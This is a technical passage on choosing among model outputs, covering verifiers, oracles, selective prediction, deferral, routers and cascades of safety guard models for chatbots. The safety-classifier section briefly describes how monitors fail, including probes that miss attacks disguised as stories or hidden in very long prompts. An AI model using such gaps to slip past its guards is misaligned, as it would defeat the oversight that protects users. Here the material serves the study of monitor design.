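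Exact matching can penalize a good plan that differs from the expert's, but this explains few of the failures. When Chen and colleagues examined 60 cases in which a wrong plan outvoted a correct one, 57 of the winning plans had real errors, such as choosing the wrong tool or passing it the wrong data.

### Learned verifiers

A learned verifier reads each attempt and estimates whether it is correct. It can select a correct answer that only a minority of attempts reached, but it can also overrule a correct majority. When Chen and colleagues gave a verifier the specifications of all the tools, it corrected 90 of the majority vote's errors but overturned 175 of its correct choices. In the inverse-reasoning study, by contrast, a verifier cut the selection error on Countdown, an arithmetic game, from 24.7% to 3.1%. On school math problems, it barely beat the vote overall, 76.5% to 75.4%, and did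 worse than the vote where most attempts were correct.

Even a small rate of false acceptance matters when correct attempts are rare. The verifier in the first table accepts 5% of wrong attempts. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, only 17% of accepted attempts are correct. Pass@k approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, but the system's accuracy on that question never exceeds 17%, because extra attempts produce more wrong answers that the verifier accepts as well as more correct ones.

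*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, points out that a strong verifier can also beat majority vote by solving the question itself and picking the attempt that matches its answer. The gain then comes from using a better model, which might have done as well without the attempts. In the study's tests of five verifiers, the weakest gained the most from seeing the candidate answers, and weak ones tended to choose by an answer's position in the list. Some gains did come from selection, and on one benchmark a verifier based on a different model beat majority vote by 7.94 points.

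### Exact checkers

An exact checker accepts an attempt if and only if it is correct, as a program can do for a finished Sudoku grid. A system with such a checker therefore scores pass@k, the same as the oracle. Variety then has no drawback except the extra computation, and training for pass@k optimizes what the user will get.

Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language, come closest to identifying a correct attempt without a label. They need only the statement and the proof, so a model can fail a thousand times and still deliver a correct proof on the next attempt, even if nobody knew the proof beforehand. Test suites do something similar for software, though a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests missed.

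The checker must also check the right problem. If a model mistranslates an ordinary problem into formal language, a valid proof may answer a different question. Vaidya and colleagues describe this risk for questions where the model must first draw the causal diagram from a text. Their program checks each answer against the model's own diagram, so one missing arrow can make an invalid answer pass.

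Most tasks have no such checker. No program can establish that a summary is fair or that advice suits the person who asked for it. In mathematics, developers can reward a correct number in training because they have the answer key, but a user who asks a new question doesn't have one. Unless the number comes with a formal proof, the system has to choose among its attempts by voting or using a verifier. A high pass@k therefore predicts the performance of a deployed theorem prover much better than that of a deployed adviser, even if both use the same model.

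### Speech recognition: what the 81% counts

Speech recognition has no exact checker either. In *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, Novosad (2026) studied a small recognizer on 2,864 recordings of people reading aloud. Its default transcripts had a word error rate of 6.02%. An oracle that used the reference transcript to pick the best of up to 128 candidates reached 3.53%.

Eleven methods for choosing among 16 candidates using the recognizer's own scores or acoustic features gave no significant improvement. Selection improved with the help of RoBERTa, a language model used to score how plausible each candidate was as English. Taking the most plausible candidate raised the error rate to 9.75%, since fluent English may not be what the speaker said. Novosad's selector instead weighted the candidates by plausibility and picked the one with the smallest weighted average difference from the others.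 This works like a majority vote in which similar transcripts count toward each other, and it reached an error rate of 5.53%.

In Novosad's analysis, this selector recovers 0.47 of the 2.49 points by which the oracle beats the default transcripts, leaving 2.01 points, or 81%, unrecovered. That 81% is not a share of all the remaining errors. Oracle selection from the same candidates would remove 2.00 points of the final 5.53% error rate, or about 36%. The other 3.53 points would remain because no candidate does better.

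Some of the 81% may be out of reach for any selector, because two wordings can sound alike and both make sense. The selector picked the oracle's transcript in only 14% of the recordings where a candidate beat the default, but its choice was within one word of the oracle's in 83% of them. As with SAM's near-identical masks, most wrong choices were only slightly worse than the oracle's.

Adding candidates helped the oracle more than the selector. Going from 4 candidates to 128 lowered the oracle's error rate from 5.25% to 3.53% and the selector's from 6.20% to 5.53%, so the gap between them roughly doubled.

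Novosad also tried to improve the recognizer by rewarding its better candidates in training. On the training recordings, the default transcripts had an error rate of 1.09% and the oracle's choices had 1.08%, so the labels were almost no help in telling good candidates from bad ones. All four training runs made the recognizer 6.2 to 8.9 points worse on new recordings.

### Robotics: an oracle that cannot count luck

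Choosing among a robot's possible actions raises a further problem, because the outcome depends on what happens after the choice. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (Gao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines models that propose a short sequence of actions and predict the camera images that will follow. The robot carries out the sequence, gets another from the model, and repeats this until it succeeds or runs out of time.

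The usual oracle restores a simulator to the same moment, tries each proposed sequence once, and keeps the one with the best final outcome. With 16 proposals, this raised success from 46.1% to 58.3%. But the later actions are partly random, so the winning proposal may have won only because of a lucky continuation. The same kind of noise inflates oracle scores for language models that sample their answers.

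To remove the luck, Gao and colleagues continued each proposal several times. Let Y(c, j) be 1 if proposal c succeeds in continuation j and 0 if it fails. The two oracles score

usual oracle = average over j of max over c of Y(c, j)

held-out oracle = average over j of Y(b(j), j)

where b(j) is the proposal that succeeded most often in all the continuations except j. The held-out oracle still uses outcomes that a deployed robot wouldn't have, but it can't choose a proposal because of the luck that it is scored on. The usual oracle led the average proposal by 10.2 points, and the held-out oracle by 0.9.

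The held-out oracle chose using only three continuations here, so it could miss real differences between proposals. Its lead is therefore a lower bound on what a perfect selector could gain. Gao and colleagues had 17 continuations on another benchmark, so they could also estimate an upper bound. A perfect selector could gain between 24% and 52% of the usual oracle's lead for one model, and between 33% and about 65% for two others. Luck clearly accounted for most of the lead in the first experiment, but it may account for as little as a third for these last two models.

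The proposals were nearly identical, so there was little to select between. The researchers created variety by shifting the model's proposed movement by about 2 to 10 centimeters in different directions. The held-out oracle then beat the model's own proposal by 4.5 to 16 points. With the largest shifts, however, the average shifted proposal was 7 to 14 points worse than the original, so choosing one at random would have hurt performance.

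The model's built-in estimate of success was good at telling promising situations from hopeless ones, but its ranking of proposals within a situation was almost unrelated to their outcomes, so it couldn't be used to make this choice. Gao and colleagues therefore trained two small predictors on the results of the simulated continuations. The first predicts whether the model's own proposal will fail. The second ranks twelve shifted versions of the proposal and chooses one, but only if the first predicts failure.

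In complete simulated tasks, this selector raised success from 76.9% to 81.6%. On tasks the selector had not been trained on, success rose from 62.6% to 69.8%. In a separate test of single decisions, knowing when to depart from the proposal was not enough. With the same failure predictor, the learned ranking gained 2.0 points per decision, always shifting in the direction that had worked best in training gained 0.1, and a random shift lost 1.9.

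## Selective prediction: deciding when to answer

A system with a single model can still choose whether to answer. For example, a program that reads medical scans might report on the clear ones and leave the rest to a doctor.

A selective classifier consists of a classifier f and a score g. It answers f(x) if g(x) reaches a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct:

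coverage = P(g(x) ≥ τ)

selective accuracy = P(f(x) = y ∣ g(x) ≥ τ)

If a classifier answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 76 of them right, its coverage is 80% and its selective accuracy is 95%. The simplest score for deciding when to answer is the classifier's confidence in its answer.

### Training a network to abstain

Developers usually train a classifier to answer every input and add the threshold afterwards. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) instead trains the classifier and the score together for a chosen coverage, the fraction of inputs answered. Geifman and El-Yaniv expected this to help a network in the same way that a student who may skip half the questions in an exam does better by studying half the topics well.

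SelectiveNet has three output heads on a shared network. One predicts the label (f), one gives a score between 0 and 1 (g), and an auxiliary head (q) also predicts the label but never abstains. For m training examples and a target coverage c, the loss is

L = α [ Σᵢ g(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) / Σᵢ g(xᵢ) + λ max(0, c − ḡ)² ] + (1 − α) (1/m) Σᵢ ℓ(q(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ is an ordinary loss for one prediction and ḡ is the average score.

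The fraction is the average loss on the examples the network answers. Lowering an example's score reduces this average only if the example's loss is above it, so the network learns from the labels to abstain where f does badly. Without the squared penalty, the network could lower the average by answering only a few very easy examples. With the paper's λ of 32, answering 60% of examples when the target is 70% adds 0.32 to the bracket. The last term trains the shared layers on every example. Without it, the network tends to settle on the wrong subset before it has learned useful features.

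The score depends only on the input, so the same selector runs in training and in use, but it can still accept a different share of new data. A version trained for 75% coverage answered 80.2% of new CIFAR-10 photos. An ordinary network whose confidence threshold let through 75% of the training photos answered only 64.2% of new ones, presumably because it was more confident about photos it had already seen.

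Correcting the coverage requires no labels. Geifman and El-Yaniv ran the network on separate unlabeled photos and set τ so that the desired share passed. With 5,000 such photos, there is a 95% probability that coverage on new data will be within 2 percentage points of the target. Labels are needed only to measure how accurate the answers are at that coverage.

The table gives the error rate among the answered CIFAR-10 photos after this correction. The ordinary network's error on all photos was 6.79%.

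| Coverage | Ordinary network, confidence threshold | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

The benefit depends partly on training for the coverage that will be used. A version trained to answer 90% of inputs had an error of 0.51% when set to answer 70%, no better than the ordinary network, although this result varied considerably between runs.

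### Deferring to an expert

In learning to defer, an expert, usually a person, answers whenever the classifier does not. A mistake by whichever one answers counts as the system's mistake. The training data contains both the label y and the expert's answer m, but a deployed system has to decide whether to defer before the expert has answered.

Gradient training can't minimize the number of errors directly, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually changes no decision at all. Developers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute for the loss they care about. Mozannar and Sontag proposed one in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). It treats "defer" as an extra class, and the loss on an example is

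−log p_y(x) − 1[m = y] log p_defer(x)

where 1[m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. For a given input, the average loss is lowest when the network's outputs are proportional to the probability of each label and the probability that the expert is right. Suppose a blurry photo shows a cat with 60% probability and a dog with 40%, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The ideal outputs are then 33% for "cat", 22% for "dog" and 44% for "defer", so the system defers. In general, the ideal network defers exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier's best guess, which is also the rule that minimizes errors.

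*Who Should Predict?* (2023) calls a surrogate loss consistent if minimizing it over all measurable functions, in effect every possible classifier and deferral rule, also minimizes the original loss. Real networks learn from limited data and can represent only some of these functions. Minimizing a consistent surrogate over this smaller set may not find the best function in it.

*Who Should Predict?* therefore also proposes a surrogate with a different guarantee. If the family contains a classifier and a deferral rule that together make no errors, minimizing this surrogate finds such a pair. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves a similar result for systems that have several experts and train the classifier before the deferral rule.

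Even a perfect surrogate leads only to the best label-free selection. In the blurry-photo example, always deferring is right 80% of the time. Oracle selection, which uses whichever answer is right, would succeed 92% of the time if the expert's errors are independent of the classifier's. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) points out that the expert may have information that the classifier's input lacks, so deferral can still beat every possible classifier.

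### The perfect-ordering limit

Let a be the classifier's full-coverage accuracy, its accuracy when it answers everything. An oracle that sees the labels can't change the answers, but it can release the correct ones first. Up to coverage a, there are enough correct answers to fill the quota, so selective accuracy is 1. Beyond that, the oracle has to add wrong answers. The correct answers still amount to a share a of all inputs, and the system now answers a share c, so

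limit(c) = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

With a = 0.90 and 100 inputs, the oracle at coverage 0.80 releases 80 of the 90 correct answers and has a selective accuracy of 100%. At coverage 0.95, it releases all 90 correct answers and five wrong ones, so its selective accuracy is 90/95, or 94.7%.

A score unrelated to correctness would give 90% accuracy at any coverage. A selector that reaches 96% at coverage 0.80 therefore closes six points of the ten-point gap between random abstention and the oracle.

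The ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 93.21% accurate at full coverage. At 95% coverage, even the oracle selecting among this network's answers would have an error rate of 1.88%, compared with 4.55% for the confidence threshold. At 90% coverage, the oracle would make no errors, while the threshold's error rate was 2.89%.

Researchers often summarize performance across all coverages with the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), where risk is the error rate among the answers. Excess AURC subtracts the oracle's AURC for the same classifier. Since risk is one minus selective accuracy, excess AURC equals the area between the perfect-ordering limit and the selector's accuracy curve.

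For a classifier with accuracy a = 0.90, random abstention has an AURC of 0.100 and the oracle 0.005, so the excess is 0.095. In general, the excess AURC of random abstention is −a ln a, which rises to 0.347 at a = 0.50. Excess AURC therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as on how well the score orders its answers.

### Five sources of the gap

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the distance from the limit to five sources:

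- **Label noise:** the input does not fully determine the label, so even the best answer is sometimes wrong.
- **Approximation error:** the classifier does not always give the most likely label.
- **Ranking error:** the score accepts inputs on which the classifier is less likely to be right than on some it rejects.
- **Sampling error:** a finite test set gives an inexact estimate. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.
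- **Shift and imperfect training:** the deployed system meets different data, or training stops short of the best solution.

For a test set of unlimited size from the same distribution, their theorem bounds the gap by the sum of the first three. Take a task with labels 0 and 1. Let η(x) be the probability that the label is 1, and p(x) the probability that the classifier's answer is correct. S is the set of inputs the system accepts, and S* is the same share of inputs with the highest values of p. The printed terms are

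label noise = E[1 − max(η, 1 − η) ∣ S]

approximation error = E[|p − η| ∣ S]

ranking error = E[p ∣ S*] − E[p ∣ S]

This bound is false. Suppose η is 0.2 for every input and the classifier always answers 1. Its full-coverage accuracy is 0.2, so the limit at coverage 0.2 is 1. The classifier is equally likely to be right on every input, so selective accuracy is 0.2 whatever score is used to select inputs, and the gap is 0.8. The label noise term, as printed, is 0.2. The approximation error is zero because p equals η, and the ranking error is zero because no input is better than another, so the three terms add up to 0.2. Sampling error can't make up the difference, since it shrinks toward zero as the test set grows.

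One mistake is that the approximation error compares p with the probability of label 1 instead of the probability of the most likely label. It therefore does not reflect that this classifier always gives the less likely answer.

The proof also uses two different oracles as if they were the same. The limit is that of an oracle that sees each label, while choosing S* requires only p(x), which depends on the input alone. According to the appendix, because p averages a, the classifier must be certain to be right on at least a fraction a of the inputs. In the example, p averages 0.2, but the classifier is never certain to be right. The extended proof then omits the difference between the limit and the average of p over S*, on the grounds that the other terms bound it. In the example, that difference is 0.8. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), repeats the theorem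 without correction.

An exact version is short. Let p*(x) be the probability of the most likely label. For any coverage up to a, the limit is 1, and

gap = E[1 − p* ∣ S*] + E[p* − p ∣ S*] + (E[p ∣ S*] − E[p ∣ S])

The three terms are label noise, excess error and ranking error. When they are added, most of their parts cancel, leaving 1 − E[p ∣ S], the error rate among the accepted inputs. In the counterexample, the terms are 0.2, 0.6 and 0, which sum to the full 0.8. For coverage c above a, the limit is lower, so 1 − a/c must be subtracted from the sum.

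Both label noise and excess error have to be averaged over S*. If they were averaged over S, they would already add up to the whole gap, and adding the ranking error would count part of it twice.

The oracle outperforms the best label-free selection for a given classifier because of label noise and excess error, and that selection outperforms the deployed selector because of ranking error. Suppose a classifier always gives the most likely label, so it has no excess error, and is right 98% of the time on one half of the inputs and 82% on the other. Its full-coverage accuracy is again 90%. At coverage 0.5, the best label-free selection answers only the easier half and is 98% accurate. A selector that takes a quarter of its answers from the harder half is 94% accurate. Of its 6-point gap to the oracle's 100%, 2 points are label noise and 4 are ranking error, so a better confidence score could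 recover at most 4 points.

### What the experiments measured

The false bound does not undermine the paper's experiments, because Rabanser and Papernot changed one cause at a time and measured the total gap instead of calculating each term. Larger networks came closer to their limits than a small one did on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photos, and on a set of car photos. Selective accuracy was lower on photos that people had labeled inconsistently. The gap widened when Rabanser and Papernot corrupted the test photos or tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital.

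Most of these changes also affect full-coverage accuracy, and that alone changes the area. Results for two sizes of the language model Gemma 3 show how large this effect can be. The table's values for random abstention are calculated as −a ln a, where a is the full-coverage accuracy.

| Test | Parameters | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Random abstention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
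| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

A larger model does reduce the gap, as Rabanser and Papernot conclude, but only by about as much as expected from its higher accuracy. Measured against random abstention, the larger model's confidence was no better than the smaller model's at separating right answers from wrong ones.

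They also divided the MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on them. The smaller model's excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Random abstention gives at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so on the noisiest questions the model's confidence was at best slightly better than chance. Low agreement may mean that a question is hard for models, not that its answer is uncertain, so this comparison doesn't isolate label noise.

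### Calibration and order

A score is calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Temperature scaling, the most common way to calibrate a trained network, divides its raw class scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, the confidence becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the difference between the higher and the lower raw score. Whatever the value of T, a larger d gives a higher confidence. The inputs therefore keep their order, the selector accepts the same ones at any given coverage, and the gap stays the same. This is true of any strictly increasing transformation of the score.

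With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how photos rank by confidence. Suppose a network gives the three classes 58%, 21% and 21% on one photo, and 51%, 46% and 3% on another. It is more confident about the first. At T = 3, its confidence falls to 41% on the first photo and 43% on the second, so the second now ranks higher. Raising the temperature increases the probability of every other class relative to the top one, which lowers confidence more when two other classes have moderate probabilities than when a single one has a high probability.

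Such swaps made little difference on CIFAR-100. The table gives excess AURC and, below it, the calibration error, which is the average distance between confidence and accuracy. Self-adaptive training revises doubtful training labels as the network learns, and the ensemble averages five separately trained networks.

| Network | Measure | Plain confidence | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
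|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Excess AURC | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | Calibration error | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Excess AURC | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | Calibration error | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Excess AURC | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | Calibration error | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

Temperature scaling almost eliminated the small network's calibration error but barely changed its excess AURC. The ensemble reduced excess AURC most, though ensembles are usually more accurate, which may explain part of the reduction.

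Substantial reordering requires information that the original confidence lacks, such as the network's internal features or disagreement between networks. Rabanser's method measures how often checkpoints saved during one training run disagree with the final prediction. On CIFAR-10 it had an excess AURC of 0.009, compared with 0.019 for plain confidence and 0.007 for a five-network ensemble. A SelectiveNet in the same test reached 0.015, even though Rabanser ignored its selection score and used the classifier's confidence. Some of SelectiveNet's benefit may therefore come from how it trains the classifier.

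Rabanser and Papernot checked whether a better order was available by training a second network on held-out labeled examples to predict the classifier's mistakes from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, the second network increasingly outperformed plain and temperature-scaled confidence as the classifier trained, but it had almost no advantage over self-adaptive training or the ensemble. On the car photos, only the ensemble left little room for improvement.

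Some calibration methods can make selection worse. Histogram binning replaces all scores in a range with a single value, so the selector can no longer distinguish those inputs. The paper advises against binning and against vector scaling, which transforms the raw scores of all the classes together. Rabanser's thesis, however, lists vector scaling and a form of binning among the ways to improve the ranking of inputs.

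Calibration still matters when a threshold has a fixed meaning, such as answering only when at least 95% sure. It also matters when a selector compares components. Giving each of MARI's adapters its own temperature could change which adapter has the lowest entropy, even though it would not change how any single adapter ranks two-option questions by entropy.

### Correcting a router with unlabeled data

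Abstaining and deferring are special cases of choosing among components that carry different penalties for use. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) train several classifiers together with a router. The target loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, plus a penalty for the classifier used. A single-stage router chooses a classifier from the input alone. A cascade runs the classifiers in order and decides after each whether to continue, much as a small safety classifier can pass uncertain cases to a larger one.

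For K classes, each classifier gives scores v₁ to v_K that add up to zero. If the classifier's cost is b, its surrogate loss is

Σₖ≠ᵧ max(0, vₖ + 1/(K − 1)) + b K/(K − 1)

The ideal classifier gives the most likely class a score of 1 and every other class −1/(K − 1). The sum is zero if the most likely class is the label and K/(K − 1) otherwise. The cost is multiplied by the same factor, which keeps errors and costs in proportion. The single-stage router's total loss is the average over the classifiers, weighted by the probability the router assigns to each one.

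Liu and colleagues prove that this surrogate is consistent. They also show that with T classifiers, K classes and a single-stage router, the excess target loss is at most T(K − 1) times the excess surrogate loss. For three classifiers and three classes, the factor is 6, so a system within 0.01 of the lowest surrogate loss is within 0.06 of the lowest target loss. For a cascade, the factor is 2^(T−1)(K − 1), or 8 in the same example.

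These guarantees do not help much when labels are scarce. In the experiments, the classifiers learned quickly but the router needed far more labeled data. Liu and colleagues therefore correct a trained single-stage router without retraining it:

1. They divide the inputs into groups of similar examples.
2. The strongest classifier predicts labels for the unlabeled examples in each group. A smaller labeled set shows how far off these predictions are.
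3. From both sets, they estimate how much each alternative classifier would lower the average loss in the group, with a confidence interval.
4. They replace the router's choice only if the entire interval shows the alternative to be at least as good. If several qualify, they take the one with the largest guaranteed improvement.

They tested this on artificial data, with 1,000 labeled examples for training, another 1,000 for the correction, and 20,000 unlabeled examples. The correction fixed routing errors at a rate of 10.65% and introduced new ones at a rate of 1.45%. Both rates are presumably shares of all test inputs, in which case the router's error rate fell by 9.2 percentage points.

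The router's input in this test was a single number, which makes it easy to form 40 groups of similar examples. Grouping questions or images would be harder. The guarantee also applies only to the average of each group, not to each input. The second set of labels, used for the correction, could instead have been used to train the router. Liu and colleagues report that reusing the training labels for the correction can still help, although this breaks an assumption of the guarantee.

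The routing errors are disagreements with an oracle that uses each trained classifier's true average loss for a given input. The oracle does not use the individual example's label or the extra features that a classifier receives after the router chooses it. Its choices are therefore the best label-free selection for these classifiers, and a router could learn to match them with enough data. An oracle that used the label would instead pick whichever classifier needed the fewest resources among those that happened to be right, and even a perfect router would often disagree with it.

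## Safety classifiers: when to call the larger model

Many chatbot services use a separate model to check for misuse. This guard model reads a user's prompt, alone or with the chatbot's reply, and labels it safe or harmful so the service can block harmful exchanges. Running a large guard on every exchange is expensive. Anthropic reports in *next generation constitutional classifiers* that its earlier guards added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38%. Their replacements add about 1% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper that describes them, attributes part of the saving to a cascade in which light classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to more expensive ones.

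The simplest cascades escalate when the small guard is uncertain. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a guard of 147 million parameters with one of 8 billion. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, 43% of prompts and 35% of replies went to the large guard. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased those shares to 62% and 58%, and the two reported quality scores rose by about 4 and 5 points. Low confidence suggests that the small guard may be wrong but doesn't show that the large one would be right, so some of these calls don't help.

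### Learning which cases are hard

In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) train a router to predict when the large guard will help. They run both guards on labeled examples and mark an example as hard if the small guard is wrong and the large one is right. They mark every other example as easy, even if both guards are wrong, because calling the large guard would not help. In one hard example, a user asks for the quickest way to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small guard, Llama-Guard-3-1B, labels the exchange harmful, and the 8-billion-parameter version correctly labels it safe.

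The paper scores guards by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "harmful" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of harmful cases caught). On 1,689 test exchanges from the dataset WildGuardMix, the small guard's F1 is 0.6703 and the large guard's is 0.7085. An oracle that calls the large guard only on hard cases, which make up 89 exchanges (5.27%), reaches 0.8148. But finding those cases requires running both guards and knowing the correct label, so 5.27% understates how much the oracle uses the large guard.

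SafeRoute's router is a small network that reads the small guard's internal features for the last token. The small guard has already computed these for its own verdict, so getting them takes no extra computation. Hard examples are rare, so Lee and colleagues added seven paraphrases of each training example. The current version of the paper corrects an error that gave the small guard wrongly formatted input for about 70% of the training examples, and the results below come from the rerun.

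### What the router recovers

Routing F1 measures how well a selector finds the hard cases. SafeRoute averages 0.5045 over six test sets, compared with 0.3458 for a rule that calls the large guard whenever the entropy of the small guard's prediction exceeds 0.5 bits. On the WildGuardMix exchanges, SafeRoute scores 0.457 and the entropy rule 0.270, while calling the large guard every time would score about 0.10.

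The next table gives the F1 of the final safety verdicts.

| Test set | Small guard | Large guard | Entropy rule | SafeRoute | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, with replies | 0.670 | 0.709 | 0.715 | 0.731 | 0.815 |
| WildGuardMix, prompts only | 0.751 | 0.768 | 0.764 | 0.785 | 0.841 |
| ToxicChat | 0.311 | 0.485 | 0.457 | 0.504 | 0.614 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.667 | 0.789 | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.858 |
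| XSTest | 0.844 | 0.904 | 0.892 | 0.891 | 0.932 |
| HarmBench | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.884 |

On the first test set, SafeRoute recovers about 21% of the oracle's gain over the large guard, which is the best fixed choice. Over all six sets, SafeRoute averages about the same as the large guard but runs much faster. It checked the WildGuardMix prompts in 25 seconds, compared with 51 for the large guard alone, 31 for the entropy rule and 11 for the small guard alone. On ToxicChat, SafeRoute took 75 seconds and the large guard 149.

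The router was trained only on WildGuardMix, so the last four sets test it on unfamiliar data. It beat both guards on two of them, but the large guard alone did better on OpenAI Moderation and XSTest. With a different large guard, Granite-Guardian-3-8B, SafeRoute again had the highest routing F1 on every set. The entropy rule still gave better safety verdicts on XSTest and HarmBench, though it took longer.

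Like selection accuracy, routing F1 is a poor guide to performance, because it also penalizes calls to the large guard that only add delay. Routers that used features from two earlier layers of the small guard had a higher routing F1 than the standard router (0.527 and 0.566 against 0.505). But they called the large guard for only about 11% of cases, against 19.7% for the standard router, and their average safety F1 was lower (0.733 and 0.738 against 0.755).

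The entropy rule shows the same effect. Temperature scaling here changes only how many cases cross the fixed threshold. It sent more cases to the large guard, which raised the rule's average safety F1 from about 0.74 to 0.75 even though its routing F1 fell from 0.346 to 0.259. A fairer comparison would give the entropy rule and SafeRoute the same number of calls to the large guard.

### Missed harm and false alarms

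F1 combines two errors with very different consequences. Missed harms let dangerous exchanges through, and false alarms block legitimate users. I calculated the number of each on WildGuardMix from the published precision and recall. SafeRoute's counts are approximate because they average five training runs.

| System | Missed harms, of 282 | False alarms, of 1,407 | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
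| Small guard | 95 | 89 | 184 |
| Large guard | 107 | 37 | 144 |
| SafeRoute | about 100 | about 34 | about 134 |
| Oracle | 73 | 22 | 95 |

SafeRoute improves on the small guard only by raising fewer false alarms, and it misses slightly more harm. One reason is that 67 of the 89 hard cases are false alarms and only 22 are missed harms. If the training data has a similar mix, the router mostly learns to find false alarms. Calling the large guard can also introduce errors, because it misses 34 harmful exchanges that the small one catches. The large guard makes fewer errors overall but misses more harm than the small one, so the better choice of a single guard for every exchange depends on which error matters more.

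The result depends on the pair of guards and the data. Granite-Guardian catches far more harm than the small guard on the WildGuardMix prompts, and SafeRoute lowered the share of missed harm from 31% to 13% when it paired the two. With the original pair, SafeRoute missed less harm than the small guard on ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and HarmBench.

F1 also changes with the share of harmful requests, even if the guard stays the same. Suppose a guard flags 90% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Its F1 is about 0.92 if harmful requests are as common as in WildGuardMix, but about 0.15 if one request in a thousand is harmful, because false alarms then far outnumber correct flags.

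Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measure missed attacks and false alarms separately. They detect requests for help with cyberattacks using probes, small classifiers that read the chatbot's internal state. Their overall score gives a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions. They weight ordinary traffic so heavily because real attacks are very rare.

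Their cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and calls a language model in between. A developer can set the two thresholds independently, to be more cautious about passing a request than about blocking one. When about 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the error bars are wide. The researchers report that such a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost.

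A probe can have a low weighted error and still miss many attacks of a particular kind. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64% but missed 42% of the attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories. A simpler probe had a weighted error of 6.18% and missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts.

### The square-root bound

Lee and colleagues also limit how much a router can lose to the oracle. For each example, let I be 1 if the router calls the large guard and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 if the example is hard and 0 otherwise. D is the large guard's loss minus the small guard's. Choosing the large guard instead of the small one changes the loss by D, so

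R_adaptive − R_oracle = E[(I − t)D] ≤ E[1[I ≠ t] × |D|]

Here R_adaptive is the router's average loss, R_oracle is the oracle's, and 1[I ≠ t] is 1 when the router departs from the oracle. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of 1[I ≠ t] is √P(I ≠ t), because squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing. This gives

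R_adaptive ≤ R_oracle + M √P(I ≠ t), where M = √E[D²]

The linear bound used for MARI's adapters requires the loss to have a maximum. The square-root bound also covers the log-loss used to train guards, which has no maximum, as long as M is finite. However, its extra term shrinks slowly as wrong selections become rarer, so cutting them from 4% to 1% only halves the term.

The bound still holds with log-loss, but a router could in principle do better than this oracle. When both guards give the right verdict, the oracle uses the small one even if the large one is more confident and so has a lower loss.

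When the loss counts errors, the square-root bound adds nothing to two simpler bounds. D is then nonzero only where exactly one guard is right. On WildGuardMix, this happens in 138 exchanges (8.2% of the total), the 89 hard ones and 49 where only the small guard is right, so M is about 0.29. If a router selects wrongly 1% of the time, the linear bound caps the added error at 1 point and the square-root bound caps it at 2.9 points.

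When 15% of selections are wrong, the linear bound on the shortfall is 15 points and the square-root bound is 11.1. The shortfall can't exceed 8.2 points, though, because a wrong selection does harm only when exactly one guard is right, which happens on 8.2% of exchanges. The square-root bound is the geometric mean of the wrong-selection rate and this disagreement rate, so it is never below the smaller of the two. SafeRoute's actual shortfall on these exchanges is about 2.3 points.

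### Can more data close the gap?

Lee and colleagues argue that more training examples would tighten the bound, and that a router that learned the mark perfectly would match the oracle. The second claim is true, but more data may never produce such a router, because the mark depends on the true label.

When the two guards agree, the example is always easy. When they disagree, exactly one is right, so the router has to predict the correct label, as in the student dropout study, and that is the task the guards were trained to do. A router that found all 138 disagreements but could not tell which guard was right could match the large guard's accuracy with much less compute by calling the large guard for each disagreement. To do better, it would have to recognize some of the 49 cases where the small guard is right.

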